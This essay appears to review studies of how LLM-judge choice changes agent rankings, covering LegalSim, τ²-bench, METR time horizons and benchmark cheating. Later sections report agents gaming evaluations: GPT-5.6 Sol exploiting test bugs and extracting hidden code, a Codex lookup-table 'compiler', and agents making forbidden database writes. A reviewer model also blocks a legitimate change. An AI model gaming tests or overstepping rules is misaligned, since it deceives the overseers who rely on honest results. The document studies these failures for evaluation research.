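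A reversal is also harder to establish than an interaction, because the bandit must be truly ahead under one judge and truly behind under the other, while an interaction only requires the gap to change. The bandit's lead under the permissive judge is three lawsuits out of 60, or 0.7 standard errors. If the two policies were equally exploitative, chance would still give the bandit a lead that large more than a quarter of the time. The evidence that it trails under the strict judge is stronger, at 1.75 standard errors.

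The pair was not chosen in advance, either. Four policies make six pairs, and this one attracts attention because it reversed.

The lawsuits are probably not independent. The sixty lawsuits per policy and judge would fit a round-robin tournament in which each policy met three opponents in both roles, with ten random seeds. A third of the bandit's lawsuits would then be against PPO, and each would give both policies a score. Since the scores depend on ratios between the two sides, a lawsuit that raises the bandit's score will tend to lower PPO's, which makes the gap between them noisier than the calculation assumes. But if Badhe used the same ten seeds for both judges, some of the random variation would cancel out. The published averages don't show which effect is larger.

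The bandit may also have changed during the evaluation, because it updates its preferences after each lawsuit and Badhe mentions freezing only PPO. If the bandit kept learning, its results under one judge could depend partly on which lawsuits it had already played.

Rerunning the tournament with the same judge would show how often the two policies trade places by chance, but Badhe reports no such rerun. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) reran a different simulation, a market of AI agents, without changing its conditions. Across four pairs of reruns, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.03 to 0.21, so an agent's place in one run gave almost no indication of its place in the next. LegalSim's rankings should be more stable, because its lawsuits are more tightly constrained than an open market and its results average over many of them. The reversal between the bandit and PPO is suggestive,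 but 60 lawsuits per policy and judge are too few to establish it.

### Do the tables support the paper's other claims?

Badhe tested robustness by varying only the judge's sanction tendency. The published results do not support the paper's conclusion that stricter sanctions "reliably" lower exploit scores and flag rates, or its claim that the reductions are largest for GPT-4o, followed by the bandit.

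| Sanction tendency | Mean exploit score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 24.63 | 16.61 to 32.52 |
| 0.25 | 24.62 | 16.84 to 32.68 |
| 0.50 | 24.19 | 16.86 to 32.04 |
| 0.75 | 24.44 | 17.40 to 32.07 |
| 0.90 | 25.69 | 17.54 to 33.91 |

The mean is nearly flat, and it is highest at the strictest setting. The table reports no flag rates and pools the results of all the policies, so the heuristic's huge scores dominate the mean. If the four policies counted equally and all the bandit's scores fell to zero, the pooled mean would drop by only about 0.26, which is too small to detect when the intervals are about 16 points wide. The sweep therefore provides almost no information about the bandit or PPO, and it neither supports nor contradicts their reversal.

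The pooled mean of 24 doesn't match the main results, where averaging the four policies equally gives about 9.2. The heuristic alone averages 24.2, so the sweep may consist mostly of the heuristic's scores.

A similar test changed all costs and burdens by up to 20%. The mean score fell from 32.22 at the lowest setting to 22.02 at the highest, again with very wide intervals. Badhe concludes that these changes do not reverse any pairwise rankings, but the table contains only pooled means, not rankings.

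The flag rates are also inconsistent. The results for the two judges imply overall rates of 0.77 for the bandit and 0.81 for PPO, but a summary table gives 0.958 for both. The mean scores in the two tables match, so they probably describe the same lawsuits. The summary may count a lawsuit as flagged if either side reaches 0.6. GPT-4o and the heuristic almost always do, so the only unflagged lawsuits would be a few between the bandit and PPO. Those two would then have identical rates and the others would have rates of exactly 1.000, as the summary shows. Because such a rate is calculated per lawsuit rather than per policy, it hides any difference between the bandit and PPO.

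### The metric changes the order more than the judge does

Badhe also rates the policies with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each player's strength from the results of games. If policies $i$ and $j$ have ratings $s_i$ and $s_j$, the model's probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

PPO has the highest win rate but comes near the bottom on this measure.

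| Policy | Win rate | Bradley-Terry rating | Mean exploit score, both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.742 | −97.6 | 1.07 |
| Contextual bandit | 0.571 | 99.6 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.433 | 95.9 | 10.65 |
| Heuristic | 0.254 | −97.9 | 24.17 |

Changing the judge swaps the order of two policies that are close together, while changing the metric moves PPO from first place to third, almost level with the heuristic. The heuristic wins least often but comes first on exploit scores, which makes it look like the most dangerous policy.

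Badhe explains PPO's low rating by saying that Bradley-Terry accounts for the full set of match-ups and can favour a policy that avoids severe losses. But the model uses only who won each match, not the margin. When every policy plays every other the same number of times, the standard way of fitting the model makes each policy's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so the policy with the most wins must get the highest rating. PPO's rating and win rate therefore can't both come from the same balanced set of matches.

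In individual match-ups, the bandit reportedly wins at least 56% of its lawsuits against every opponent, GPT-4o is ahead of PPO, and PPO is ahead of only the heuristic. Even if PPO had won every lawsuit against the heuristic, its overall win rate would be at most about 65%, well below the reported 74.2%. The match-ups agree with the ratings but not with the win rates, which suggests a labelling error or two different definitions of winning.

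The match-ups on exploit scores are similarly inconsistent. Badhe describes the heuristic as the weakest there too, behind every opponent. But its average score of about 24 is larger than the other three averages combined, so it could hardly have trailed all of them in a balanced tournament.

The metrics probably do favour different policies, since winning differs from running up an opponent's costs. But some of the reordering looks like a mistake in the analysis. The claim that the order by win rate is stable depends on the win rates being reliable, and the paper's other results cast doubt on PPO's top ranking.

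### Other simulations with a judge inside

Badhe presented LegalSim at a workshop on legal language processing in November 2025, and nobody appears to have replicated it. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey, mentions it as a way to stress-test legal processes but does not re-examine its results. Some related simulations change a judge or enforcer, but none repeats Badhe's comparison.

In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the language models playing the plaintiff and the defendant fixed and varied the judge's temperament. Judges instructed to be formalist, substantive, highly empathetic or impatient all produced worse rulings than the ordinary judge, with quality scores on 30 cases between 4.57 and 4.91, compared with 5.47 for the ordinary judge. The scores measure how closely a ruling matches the real judgment in the case, so they don't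 show whether a different litigant would have done better before a different judge.

A biased judge changed how often each side sued in a simulation from *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A company tries to maximise its profits while three workers try to protect their pay and conditions, and either side can sue. In the corrupt version, any ruling or new law that favours the workers has a 70% chance of being overturned in the company's favour. The workers' lawsuits fell from an average of 7 per run to 3.66, while the company's rose from 0.83 to 4.33.

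Each version had only six runs, but the gap between the two sides changed by about 3.9 standard errors, so corruption almost certainly affected them differently. The company's final lead over the workers, 0.67 lawsuits, is only about 0.7 standard errors, so the reversal in which side sues more often could easily be chance. The two sides also have different goals and powers, so this isn't a ranking of policies competing at the same job.

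LegalSim's two judges differ both in how often they grant motions and in how often they impose sanctions, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), which simulates companies that learn to exploit regulations, tests such changes separately. Its main comparison redirects the regulator's audits without increasing their expected number, and another test increases only their number.

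*Regime-Uncertain Data Transactions* (Kabgere, 2026) gives the clearest example of a reversal. In this simulation, agents from two organisations negotiate over sharing personal data, and an enforcer audits some of the transfers. The laws that apply depend on factors such as where a person lives. One policy uses citizenship instead, so it sometimes shares more than the law allows. Another, the oracle, has exact information about which laws apply and follows them. Kabgere scores both policies by the organisations' joint payoff after fines.

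| Audit rate | Citizenship policy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.56 | 6.2 to 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 6.85 | 6.2 to 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 4.46 | 6.2 to 6.3 |

The order reverses at an audit rate of about 0.37. The reason is simple: more frequent audits cost the rule-breaker more in fines and leave the law-abiding policy almost unaffected. For a single record, Kabgere shows that obeying the law pays better once the audit rate exceeds

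$$p^*=\frac{\Delta W}{\kappa\sum f}$$

where $\Delta W$ is the joint gain from breaking the rules, $\sum f$ is the total of the fines and $\kappa$ increases the fines for sensitive data. If a violation gains the two organisations 0.36 and the fine is 1.2, for example, breaking the rule pays until the audit rate reaches 30%. For sensitive data, with the fine doubled, the threshold is 15%.

LegalSim has no similarly simple threshold, because its judge can sanction either side and each policy can respond by changing its tactics. Kabgere's reversal also depends on what the payoff includes. The payoff counts fines but not damage to reputation or harm to the people whose data the agents share. Kabgere warns against reading the citizenship policy's high payoff as a recommendation to break the law.

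## Do rankings of LLM agents survive a change of judge?

LegalSim needed new lawsuits for each judge, but several studies from 2026 gave the same saved work to different judges. The effect on the rankings ranged from almost no change to a different winner.

### Judges that have the right answer

The smallest effect comes from a test that leaves the judge little to decide. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) tests web-browsing agents on 423 hard questions in 13 languages, each with one short answer. One question requires the agent to find a video about a driving game, identify the real street that the game copies, find a bank on that street and look up a detail in the bank's 2010 remuneration report. The judge receives the correct answer and only has to decide whether the agent's answer matches it.

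At first, each model graded its own answers. Aji and colleagues then had three fixed judges grade 3,384 saved answers from eight combinations of model and search tool.

| Judge | Accuracy | Verdicts changed to wrong | Verdicts changed to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model grading itself | 21.37% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.87% | 3 | 20 |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.86% | 28 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.57% | 34 | 7 |

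No judge moved accuracy by more than 0.8 points. Aji and colleagues conclude that the rankings are robust. This is probably true for most of them, but the published figures pool all eight combinations. Using Kimi as the judge changed 41 verdicts, an average of about five per combination, and most neighbours in the ranking are at least ten correct answers apart. Two pairs are closer, at 113 against 108 and 81 against 77, and a new judge could have reversed the order of either pair.

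The search tool had a much larger effect than the judge. With their built-in search, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 31.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.1%. With Exa, an outside search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol came first at 26.7%, and the two Gemini models fell to 22.2% and 18.2%.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha et al., 2026) tested how removing the reference answer affects a judge's scoring. Five models planned sequences of tool calls for business tasks, and six judges scored the plans with and without seeing the correct sequence. A program also compared each plan with the correct sequence and scored its choice of tools, their arguments, their order and how much of the request they covered. The study measures alignment, meaning how closely each judge's scores match the program's.

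The researchers also rewrote the requests to make them vaguer, without changing the correct sequence. As the requests became harder, alignment fell 1.5 times as fast without the reference as with it. On the hardest requests without a reference, all six judges scored between 77% and 82%, although they ranged from a 20-billion-parameter model to frontier models. A larger judge therefore did little to make up for the missing reference.

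The reference did not help every judge. It lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro, perhaps because they relied on it too heavily. Alignment is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. The program compares the order of calls position by position, so if the correct sequence is A, B, C and an agent makes one harmless lookup first, every later call is out of place and the plan gets zero for order. A judge that ignores the harmless lookup then loses alignment with the program. QwQ-32B matched the program best when it had the reference, but human annotators agreed most with GPT-OSS-120B.

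### Equally strict judges with different winners

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) grades whether an assistant notices a need that the user has only implied, a task with no single right answer. It covers replies in a conversation, not actions taken with tools. In one dialogue, a user preparing an art installation says that the paperwork is final and that they will load the car after work. A reply that wishes them luck fails, while one with a packing list drawn from details they mentioned earlier passes. The benchmark calls this kind of help *recovery* because it comes after the user has signalled that the task is finished. Its other two categories cover needs that the assistant can infer earlier in the conversation.

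GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics and graded the replies, and GPT-5.5 ranked first. To check for favouritism, the researchers had two judges from other companies grade the same replies from seven models on 50 dialogues. A pass counts as one point and a partial pass as half a point. The table shows the percentage of available points each model earned.

| Model graded | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Kimi K2.6 as judge |
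|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | **69.2** | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | **64.6** | **64.6** |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7 | 53.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 51.5 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.1 | 53.1 | 52.5 |
| Average | 57.5 | 57.4 | 58.4 |

The three judges are almost equally strict on average, but GPT-5.5 wins under one and Qwen3.5-397B under the other two. This casts doubt on GPT-5.5's lead, but it doesn't establish that Qwen is better, since each score is uncertain by about six or seven points either way and Qwen's lead under Claude is only 0.9 points.

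Each judge also gave its own company's model a higher score than either of the other judges did. If the judges were interchangeable, this would happen about one time in 27.

GPT-5.5 ranks first at recovery under all three judges, but its lead over the second-best model shrinks from 25.5 points under the original judge to 8.2 under Claude and 5.0 under Kimi. Almost all of the change comes from GPT-5.5's score, which falls from 52.9 to 35.7 and 33.7. The runner-up's score stays between 27 and 29, so the new judges were not stricter with every model. With only about 50 recovery replies per model, chance alone could produce a five-point lead.

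Harfi and colleagues reasonably treat the smaller margins as the more conservative estimates, but the larger margin could still be right. Human raters agreed with GPT-5.4 more closely on recovery than on the other two categories, though on only 18 replies, and the study did not compare the other two judges with people. All three judges also used rubrics written by GPT-5.4, so any preference built into the rubrics would affect all of them.

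### Agents that are far apart and agents that are close

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compares judges' ratings with an independent measure of success. It uses τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a retailer and can look up or change records. After each conversation, checks that are mostly automatic, such as inspecting the database, determine whether the agent did what the task required. The 25 agents were based on 13 models, all but one run at two settings of randomness, and their success rates ranged from 28% to 87%. Four judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, rated about 3,700 transcripts on a scale from 1 to 7. They could see the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls.

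All four judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order as a ranking by actual success. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation with the ranking by actual success was 0.94 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.84 for GPT-5.5.

These correlations are high partly because most pairs of agents are easy to tell apart. In 211 of the 300 pairs, the success rates differ by at least ten percentage points, and Opus 4.8, the main judge, ranked the less successful agent higher in only 0.9% of them. In the 87 closer pairs, it did so 31% of the time. When the gap was under five points, it did so 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. GPT-5.5 made more errors than Opus 4.8, misordering 39.1% of the close pairs and 7.6% of the wide ones.

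Among the 11 most successful agents, no judge's rank correlation was higher than 0.51, and none was clearly different from zero. A company choosing which agent to release is usually comparing strong candidates like these. The table shows how two of the judges ranked some of the agents.

| Agent | Success rate | Rank by success | Rank by Opus 4.8 | Rank by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, more random | 87% | 1 | 4 | 9 |
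| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B, more random | 59% | 12 | 12 | 4 |

GPT-5.5 ranked this Qwen agent above every Claude agent, although the best of them succeeded 28 percentage points more often.

The 31% figure measures how often the judge fails to reproduce the order by success on the same transcripts. It is not the rate at which a company would pick the truly worse agent, because the order by success is itself uncertain for close agents. A strong agent's success rate has a standard error of about three points, so if one agent is truly five points better than another, a test of this size would rank it lower about 12% of the time. The 31% is also a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 11.6% to 50.0%, because the agents come from only 13 models.

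Averaging the four judges did not help, and again put 27 of the 87 close pairs in the wrong order. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to the judges' tendency to reverse the same pairs. But another count in the paper, which compares five signals including a rating of customer satisfaction, suggests that the errors are less uniform. At least 1 of the 5 signals was wrong on 60 of the close pairs, but all 5 were wrong together on only 4. Refusing to rank a pair when the judge's scores were too close cut the error rate to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs unranked.

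The study also reports that judges favour agents from their own family. Opus 4.8 generally gives higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the difference is 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the others. This doesn't show which judge is responsible. Opus 4.8 ranked the four strongest Claude agents lower than their success rates warranted, and GPT-5.5 ranked them lower still, so GPT-5.5 underrating Claude agents would explain the results at least as well as Opus 4.8 overrating them. Most of the Claude agents are also strong, so some of the 0.75 points could come from Opus 4.8 giving good work from any agent more credit than GPT-5.5 does.

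### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Companies often check an automated judge against human ratings of how satisfying a conversation was. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 conversations. In 23 of the 40 they found satisfactory, the agent had failed the customer's task. That is 57.5%, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample, so the ratings did not help predict success.

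These ratings can also put agents in the wrong order. The sample came from 12 versions of one agent, some of which the researchers had deliberately broken. One version could take only six steps before the conversation was cut off, and it never completed a task. It still had the second-highest satisfaction score, 4.64 out of 7, because each turn reads as helpful until the cutoff. The standard version completed 67% of its tasks but scored 4.15.

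The researchers then gave language models two roles. As a shopper who sees only the conversation and rates how it felt, a model had a 49% chance of scoring a random successful conversation above a random failed one, no better than guessing. As an operations supervisor who also sees the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, it had a 73% chance. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the supervisor's extra evidence, but the model was also asked a different question in each role, which may explain part of it.

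How well a simpler check, based only on whether the conversation ended normally, ranks agents depends on how they fail. On the 12 versions, its ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with success, compared with 0.80 for the language-model judge, because the broken versions mostly failed by being unable to finish. On the main set of 25 agents, 96.5% of failures ended normally, and the correlation fell to 0.51.

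### More evidence does not always make a better judge

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) varied the evidence while keeping the judge's task the same. It compared 12 language-model judges with expert labels for 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents. It also tested the rule-based checkers that the original benchmarks use.

The checkers were too strict. They passed only 55.9% of the successful runs, though 83.8% of the runs they passed had succeeded. GPT-4o, the judge whose passes were most reliable, passed 83.1% of the successful runs, but only 69.8% of the runs it passed had succeeded. These figures imply that the checkers' reported success rate was about two-thirds of the true rate and GPT-4o's was about 1.2 times the true rate.

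The researchers then varied the information about the final web page that they gave a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini. With neither a screenshot nor a text outline of the page, it recognised 73.9% of successes, and 60.7% of its passes were correct. A screenshot raised these figures to 78.3% and 64.5%, and the text outline raised them to 86.1% and 61.5%. The screenshot made the judge more accurate on both successes and failures. The outline mainly made it more permissive, since the figures imply that it passed more failures as well as more successes. These models are now old, and newer ones may use the same evidence better.

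### A judge that is consistent and usually too lenient

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found a much larger disagreement on τ²-bench. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, repeatedly attempted 90 airline and retail tasks, for a total of 2,160 episodes. In one episode, the agent cancels a reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's rules do not allow it, and the conversation ends politely. The judge passes the episode, but the benchmark's own scoring fails it because the reservation is gone from the database.

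The judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, read each transcript twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the database scoring failed, and failed only 17 of those that the database scoring passed. The judge was therefore consistently lenient, and its consistency doesn't show that its verdicts were right.

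The database scoring can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand without seeing any automated verdict. After weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 episodes, the database scoring matched their labels for task success 81.8% of the time, and the judge matched them 58.4% of the time. Passing every episode would have matched them 56.8% of the time.

Eleven of the labelled episodes contained a *forbidden write*, meaning that the agent changed the database when it should have refused. The judge passed all 11. Adding the company's rulebook to the prompt did not help, and the judge still passed 10 or 11 when given full transcripts instead of shortened ones. Im then tried stronger judges, with and without the rulebook. The table also includes a simple write check, which compares whether the task required a database change with whether one happened.

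| Judge | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Share of a true gap preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 89% | 2% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with rulebook | 11 | 0 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 77% | 9% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with rulebook | 0 | 40 | 0% | 74% | 26% |
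| Write check | 0 | 2 | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Database scoring | 0 | 9 | 16% | 20% | 64% |

The last three columns follow from Im's weighted figures for task success. The final column is $t-f$, which assumes that the agents being compared have equal error rates. These values are approximate because there are only 120 labelled episodes.

With the rulebook, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write but marked 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes as failures. If two agents' true success rates differed by ten percentage points, their expected scores would differ by only 2.6 points with the rulebook, compared with 4.6 without it. A company that only wants to stop forbidden writes might accept the smaller gap, but the stricter judge is worse for comparing how well agents do their job.

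Im does not establish why the rulebook had this effect. The judge may have failed agents for breaking a procedural rule even when they corrected the mistake. The human annotators agreed to forgive such mistakes if the final result followed the rules, so some of the judge's apparent errors could reflect a harsher reading of the rulebook. The annotators also found rule-following hard to judge, and their agreement on it was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.31).

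The write check's perfect result on forbidden writes is weak evidence of its accuracy, because Im counts an episode among the 11 only if it contains an unexpected write, which is what the check detects. Agreement with the human labels on task success is a fairer test. The check scored 76.6% on it, against 73.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the rulebook, but the difference could be due to chance. The check also requires advance information about whether each task needs a write, and it doesn't test whether the agent wrote the right thing.

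Im also put a judge in the environment. In some episodes, GPT-4.1 mini reviewed each proposed write before it happened, and in the strictest setting it could block the write and end the episode. This did not significantly reduce forbidden writes. In one retail episode, the reviewer rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, and the episode ended with the order unchanged. It rejected the change mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. That information was at character 950 of a database record, and the reviewer received only the first 800 characters.

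### Why the two customer-service studies differ

*GAUGE* and Im's study used the same benchmark. *GAUGE* found rankings that were nearly right, while Im's study found a judge that agreed with database scoring only slightly more than half the time. Both results can hold because mistakes on single episodes partly cancel out in an agent's average score, and most pairs of agents in *GAUGE* had scores far enough apart that the remaining errors mattered little.

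Averaging helps less with Im's main judge, which passed about 96% of episodes. At the error rates in the table, someone using GPT-4.1 mini without the rulebook would need roughly 11,000 episodes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point difference. With GPT-5.6 Sol, also without the rulebook, they would need about 1,800. Im tested only two agents, both from the same model family, so the study does not show how often a judge this lenient would reverse a ranking.

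## What if judges disagree on whether cheating counts as success?

The judges in the customer-service studies disagreed about whether an agent had completed its task. Judges can also agree on what an agent did and still score it differently, because only one of them gives credit for a result obtained by cheating. Suppose an agent has to write a program that passes a set of hidden tests, and it finds the expected answers in a file it was not supposed to open. A permissive judge passes the run because the output is correct, and a strict judge fails it. The strict rule lowers only the scores of agents that cheat, so it can easily change a ranking.

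### The 50% time horizon

The largest published effect of such a rule comes from METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI models. Its main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the time a human expert needs to complete tasks at which an agent succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the average of their successful times sets each task's length. The agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which with task length on a logarithmic scale has the form

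$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the probability is one half. If $\beta$ is small, the curve is nearly flat where it crosses 50%, and a modest change in the pass rate on long tasks can move $h$ a long way.

A hypothetical agent shows how much the horizon can change depending on whether cheating counts as success. The agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks without cheating. In 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly 9 times, fails honestly 5 times and passes by cheating 6 times. The table gives the horizon from a curve drawn through its pass rates at the two task lengths.

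| Treatment of the cheating runs | Pass rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 9 of 20 (45%) | about 13 hours |
| Drop | 9 of 14 (64%) | about 44 hours |
| Count as successes | 15 of 20 (75%) | about 256 hours |

The pass rate less than doubles, but the horizon grows 20-fold. The last two horizons are extrapolations, since the agent attempted no task longer than 16 hours.

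### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR found much the same spread when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide the scores.

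METR does not treat any of the three estimates as a robust measurement, because all of them depend heavily on which cheating runs it caught. Dropping those runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of that estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time work. The permissive estimate is far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable, and the strict estimate's interval also extends past that point. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the published evaluation, but METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

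The three rules make different assumptions about what the agent would have done if it could not cheat. Let $s$ be the share of runs it passes honestly, $c$ the share it passes by cheating, and $q$ the share of those cheating runs that it would otherwise have solved. Its honest success rate would then be

$$s + q\,c$$

The strict rule assumes $q=0$ and the permissive rule assumes $q=1$. Dropping the cheating runs gives $s/(1-c)$, which assumes that the agent would have succeeded on them as often as it did on the rest. This estimate is too high if agents cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. The loss of several long tasks from Sol's data suggests that this may have happened there.

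### Could the rule change which model comes first?

If agent B leads agent A under the strict rule, A overtakes it under the permissive rule when

$$c_A - c_B > s_B - s_A$$

Suppose agent A passes 40% of its runs honestly and 30% by cheating, while agent B passes 50% honestly and 5% by cheating. B leads 50% to 40% if the judge counts cheating as failure, and A leads 70% to 55% if the judge counts it as success. A also leads, 57% to 53%, if the judge excludes the cheating runs from the total.

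Sol may be a real case of this reversal. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the strict estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The permissive estimate of over 270 hours would put it above both, but a fair comparison has to apply the same rule to every model, and the permissive rule might raise their estimates too. Sol would probably gain the most, since its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. The reversal is only a possibility, because the permissive estimate is outside the range that the tasks can measure and the strict one is too uncertain to determine Sol's rank.

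Cheating inflated scores unevenly in a larger comparison by the security company Dreadnode. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. One model never cheated, while cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. Differences that large could easily change a ranking. If cheating counted as success, a model that passed 40% of the challenges but solved only 8% without cheating would rank above a model that never cheated and solved 30%. But the number of runs implies one attempt per challenge and prompt, so a single challenge moves a model's score by more than four percentage points, and the ranking of models with close scores is unreliable.

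Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. The harshest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four models cheated more when told not to.

A benchmark can also make the choice of rule matter less by preventing cheating from earning credit. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 combinations of model and agent software on 20 long programming tasks, for a total of 1,300 runs. A language-model judge helped give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The score reached 0.3, the level for a first step towards an exploit, in 13.8% of runs, and 0.85, the level for a deliberate bypass in the submitted work, in 10.2%. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these bypasses, and none earned credit. The pass rates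 are therefore the same whether one fails the cheating runs or accepts the benchmark's own result.

Dropping the runs where an agent cheated would still distort the comparison, in favor of the agent that cheated more. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. All of those runs failed, so removing them would multiply GPT-5.5's pass rate by about 1.35 and leave Claude's almost unchanged. The audit can also miss exploits that leave no trace, so some passes that look honest may not be.

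### When the grader is a test suite

Programmers often grade an agent's code by running automated tests, and a program that cheats will pass unless one of the tests exposes it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference stricter tests make. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests check whether the features work together. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

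One search for a working C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) produced a complete reversal. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote many candidate programs, and a search procedure kept the one with the highest visible score.

| Candidate | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

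Codex built the lookup table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing the outputs. Its "compiler" recognised each program and printed the stored answer without compiling anything. The search procedure chose the lookup table over the genuine compiler.

All the models scored nearly the same on the visible tests, much as agents do with an extremely permissive judge. Their scores on the hidden tests were far apart, and weaker models generally did worse. The hidden tests therefore separated models that the visible tests could hardly rank, but they did not reverse an established ranking.

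Zhao and colleagues define reward hacking as the gap between the visible and hidden test scores, but a gap can appear without cheating. They inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits such as the lookup table. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and failed to connect them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones for this reason, and it seems harsh to call that cheating.

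The same study includes a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision and that nobody had tuned to SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The gap arose mostly because it accepted invalid programs that a C compiler should reject. Of the 299 hidden tests for this task, 61 check for such errors. A compiler that handled every valid program but rejected no invalid ones would therefore lose about 20 percentage points on the hidden tests and look like a reward hacker. This makes the gap a poor way to tell which agent cheats, even though the hidden score is good evidence of whether the software works.

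An earlier version of the study, printed with the paper, shows that even which model hacks most can depend on the task. In that version, a run counted as hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score did not. On code for graphics chips, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate (84.0%) and GPT-5.1-Codex the lowest (70.5%). On ten algorithm problems, GPT-5.1-Codex had the highest (55.7%) and Claude the lowest (33.3%), although the rates on these problems are very uncertain.

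### Who decides that a run is cheating?

The strict rule requires judging whether an agent cheated as well as whether it succeeded. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking of 20 models by how often they cheat. It lists rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest rate, 62.8%. The tracker's main page does not identify the judge that classified the runs or give results from a second judge.

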